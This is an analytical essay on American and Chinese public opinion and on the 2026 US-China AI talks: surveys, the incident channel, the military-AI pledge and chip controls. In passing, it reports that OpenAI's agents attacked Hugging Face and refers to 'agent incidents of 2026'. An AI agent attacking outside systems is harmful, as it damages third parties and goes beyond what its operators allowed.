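Trump and Xi also met in South Korea for trade talks in October 2025, early enough to affect the January survey. Some of the improvement may just be a recovery from 2023, when favourable opinion was the lowest in Pew's online surveys.

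Young adults replacing older ones can explain very little of the fall in the share of Americans who call China an enemy. Americans under 50 are much less likely than older people to do so (20% against 38%), and the gap is widest among Republicans (32% against 55%). But if 4% of the adult population turned over in two years, and the newcomers were 30 points less likely to call China an enemy than the people they replaced, the national figure would fall by only about one point. Most of the change must have come from people who changed their minds.

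### What Americans want done about AI

Americans can become less hostile towards China in general and still worry about Chinese AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and how concerned they would be if China led instead. On each question, 72% gave a score of at least 6, and more than a third gave a 10.

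People who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND accounted for age, sex and education. But familiarity made little difference to how much people worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry comes from how people see competition with China in general, not from fears about AI. If so, the worry should fall as opinion of China improves, even if Chinese AI keeps getting better.

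The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. People rated their own familiarity with AI, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day may know nothing about Chinese military systems. Worry was also high among people who knew little about AI, which left less room for it to rise. A better test would be to follow the same people for several years and check whether their worry about Chinese AI fell when their opinion of China improved.

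A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI. Pew and RAND asked different questions, so the difference from RAND's 72% isn't necessarily a decline. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called American leadership "somewhat" important, and many of them might have given it a 6 or 7 out of 10. Older people and Republicans cared most about leading, and they are also the most likely to call China an enemy.

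In the same June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. Image theory holds that people see a threatening country as an enemy when it is about as powerful as their own, which might imply more hostility from a public that thinks it is behind. But fewer Americans saw China as an enemy than in 2024. This is a weak test of the theory, because Pew asked the two questions in different surveys and Americans may have thought for years that China was ahead.

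Many Americans also say they would accept a smaller lead in return for safer AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, although they cared more about the lead than Democrats did.

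These voters still cared about the rivalry. In an earlier Change Research survey from March 2025, majorities supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. As in the 2018 experiment on messages about an arms race, people wanted two things that may conflict, and most chose safety when pollsters made them choose. That choice may reflect their opinion of AI more than their opinion of China. In February 2026, Swartz adds, 70% of voters expected AI to change their lives within five years, and more of them expected the change to be for the worse than for the better. Answering a pollster also carries no risk, so voters might choose differently after a Chinese company had visibly overtaken OpenAI.

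### Would either public accept international rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, put similar choices to 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in the United States and China. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This random variation let the researchers work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

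Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. The exceptions were Chinese respondents, who preferred national regulation, and Americans, who had no clear preference. Americans strongly favoured safety over innovation. Chinese respondents also favoured safety, but that result was not statistically clear.

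The American and Chinese publics, whose governments would have to agree, are the least drawn to international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's preferences tend to reflect their country's competitive position. Hostility could explain the result, but someone in Shanghai might also choose national rules because she trusts Beijing to write them. The experiment also did not ask about an agreement between the United States and China. Across the seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, an area where Trump and Xi later found some agreement.

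### What can surveys show about Chinese opinion?

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. Four in five thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. Many of them wanted cooperation for reasons other than human survival, perhaps because they also worried about surveillance and misinformation.

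Graduates of these two universities often become influential, so their opinions matter, but they are not typical of people in China. The survey also didn't measure whether students saw the United States as an enemy, and a student could think cooperation was necessary and still expect the Americans to cheat.

A more serious problem is that Chinese respondents may not feel free to answer honestly. Corvino and Li kept the answers anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Support for cooperation matched the government's position, so the survey cannot distinguish sincere agreement from caution. Respondents may have felt freer in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, because choosing between imaginary proposals reveals less about a person's politics. But Chinese respondents in that study leaned towards national rules, which is also a safe answer.

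Researchers could reduce this problem with a list experiment. They would give half of the respondents four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The United States is China's enemy". Everyone would say only how many statements they agreed with. If the first group agreed with 2.1 on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of the second group would have agreed with the sensitive statement, but nobody would know which ones. Repeating this every year would produce a rough Chinese counterpart to Pew's enemy series, though with less precise estimates.

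### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The AI talks began under Biden, with officials from both countries meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks produced little else before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

After that visit, officials on both sides said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that it would include a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". But AI was not the main subject. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

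Some of the talks' supporters in Washington justified them by American self-interest rather than trust. In July, former American officials argued that discussing AI safety would give the United States valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument might persuade senators who are suspicious of the talks, but it would also give officials in Beijing who read it a reason to send less candid experts.

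Negotiators discussed AI again a few days before Xi visited Washington in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider consultations candid and constructive. At the summit, the two sides created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. The next exchange would take place by November, according to the American fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

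The two governments even had a small disagreement over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. In its statement, China said only that it respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

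Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other, and on how to protect sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which no longer seemed far-fetched after the agent incidents of 2026.

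Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

On 10 November, Bessent explained the administration's approach in a speech in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also said their interests would not always coincide and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

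### The promise about military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much further depends on which half of Bessent's sentence one reads. If a small drone picked its own target during a minor clash, it would break a rule about "any" military decision, but perhaps not a rule about "major" actions. Settling the question would take a written text, but the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.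 Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise would work in practice.

The Chinese account was even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". He could have meant weapons or AI in general.

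This promise, like the earlier one on nuclear weapons, is weak evidence of either side's intentions, because an aggressive government could make it too. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a human made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The promise could still be useful if officers in both armed forces started asking what it requires of them.

### One official, several audiences

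Bessent's repeated remarks about Chinese AI in 2026 show how far official language had changed. In June, a month after the Beijing summit, he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he told an event hosted by the conservative website Breitbart that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) also quotes him as saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

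Two months later, in November, he was warning against misunderstanding. His audience may explain the change in tone, since he was speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which exists to improve those relations. Ten days after that, on CNBC, he used both kinds of language, saying that the United States "must stay ahead" because Chinese models were dangerous, and then defending the military agreement as having "nothing to do with competition".

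Treasury Secretary Bessent had good reason to warn about Chinese models if criminals or spies were using them to attack American networks. But he also claimed that "any" AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models, according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Bessent may have meant only deliberate attacks, but taken literally, his claim blames China alone for a danger that both countries face.

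Trump's account of what China wanted changed even faster. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. During Xi's visit, according to Al Bayan, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress because the United States was so far ahead. Xi had said publicly that AI must stay under human control. If Trump heard this as an attempt to slow America down, he may have devalued a sensible idea because a rival proposed it. He could also have been right, since the country that is behind gains most when the leading country pauses.

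### Warmer words, tighter controls

Trump and Xi appeared very friendly when they met in Shenzhen. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two men hugged. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes friction around the meeting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear.

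On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few of them. He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind.

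Shortly before the May summit, the White House was still accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and American developers were making similar complaints about distillation. Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that discussing chips in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. The governments have more or less done this, so the AI talks can make progress without either side giving up anything important to the competition.

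Trump also continued to reject global rules. At the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports, although he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He told reporters the two countries would have "joint guardrails" and, in the same press conference, that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements are compatible if he accepts private understandings with Xi but no international body that could restrain American companies.

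American voters might not find it strange to combine agreements with chip controls, since a country can want fewer dangerous weapons in the world and also want its rival to have less capable ones. Corvino and Li cite two polls from 2023 in which 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI from drone warfare, and 71% of adults disapproved of Nvidia selling powerful chips to China.

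### What has moved so far?

Fewer Americans now see China as an enemy, and the decline began without a summit to prompt it. It is much harder to know what officials believe, because they speak publicly to achieve particular aims and nobody publishes confidential surveys of them.

Speech about China has softened more than speech about AI. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or a change of regime. He said that taking China so seriously was a mark of respect. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes this as a more measured approach from Colby, who helped to design the defence strategy of both Trump administrations. He still insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia, but he described China as a competitor with its own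 interests. Trump and Bessent, meanwhile, continued to describe AI as something that one country wins.

The two governments have added ways to talk but dismantled little of what they built for the rivalry. Besides the AI dialogue and incident channel, they now have joint boards for trade and investment. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month. But Washington has kept and extended the chip controls, and the Pentagon plans a new command for autonomous warfare, which Hegseth announced days after Xi left Washington.

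### A reversal, or a truce between two men?

Someone who believes that a reversal is under way can point to the order of events. Americans softened toward China before politicians did, so they were not simply following their leaders, and a president who eases tensions with China now has less to fear from voters than in 2024. Trump's reputation for toughness may help too, as Nixon's did. Also, neither government cancelled the meeting in Shenzhen, although the spying allegations, the new chip limits and the war in Iran could each have served as an excuse.

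Slow progress would not count against this view. The United States and China did not open embassies until years after Nixon went to Beijing, and most of the public's goodwill also came years later. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. A government might also have good reasons to keep its chip controls after it stops seeing the other country as an enemy, because a competitor's military can be dangerous too.

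The case for a truce begins with Trump's remark to Xi, which Ng quotes from Shenzhen, that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump meant it as reassurance, but the arrangement is weak because the promise about military AI rests on what the two men said to each other, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Colby described the softer strategy as in line with the president's agenda, so another president could ask him or his successor for a different strategy.

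The American and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to a South China Morning Post report that The Korea Times cites. If Republican voters relaxed about China because they trust Trump, they could become alarmed again under a president they distrust, even if China did nothing new.

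For AI, the evidence up to early December fits a truce better than a reversal. A reversal should show in policy as well as in tone, and the most important American policy on Chinese AI became stricter during the friendliest month of the year. The main official argument for that policy, that the United States must win, predates the summits. The change in public opinion is real but recent, and a similar fall disappeared within a year after 2022.

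Both countries could still gain from a truce if officials use the new arrangements while the two presidents get along. The incident channel would be harder to abandon once each side had reported a few accidents through it and seen the other respond sensibly. They may not have long to do this, because their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and its future was still unsettled ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi due in Miami in mid-December.
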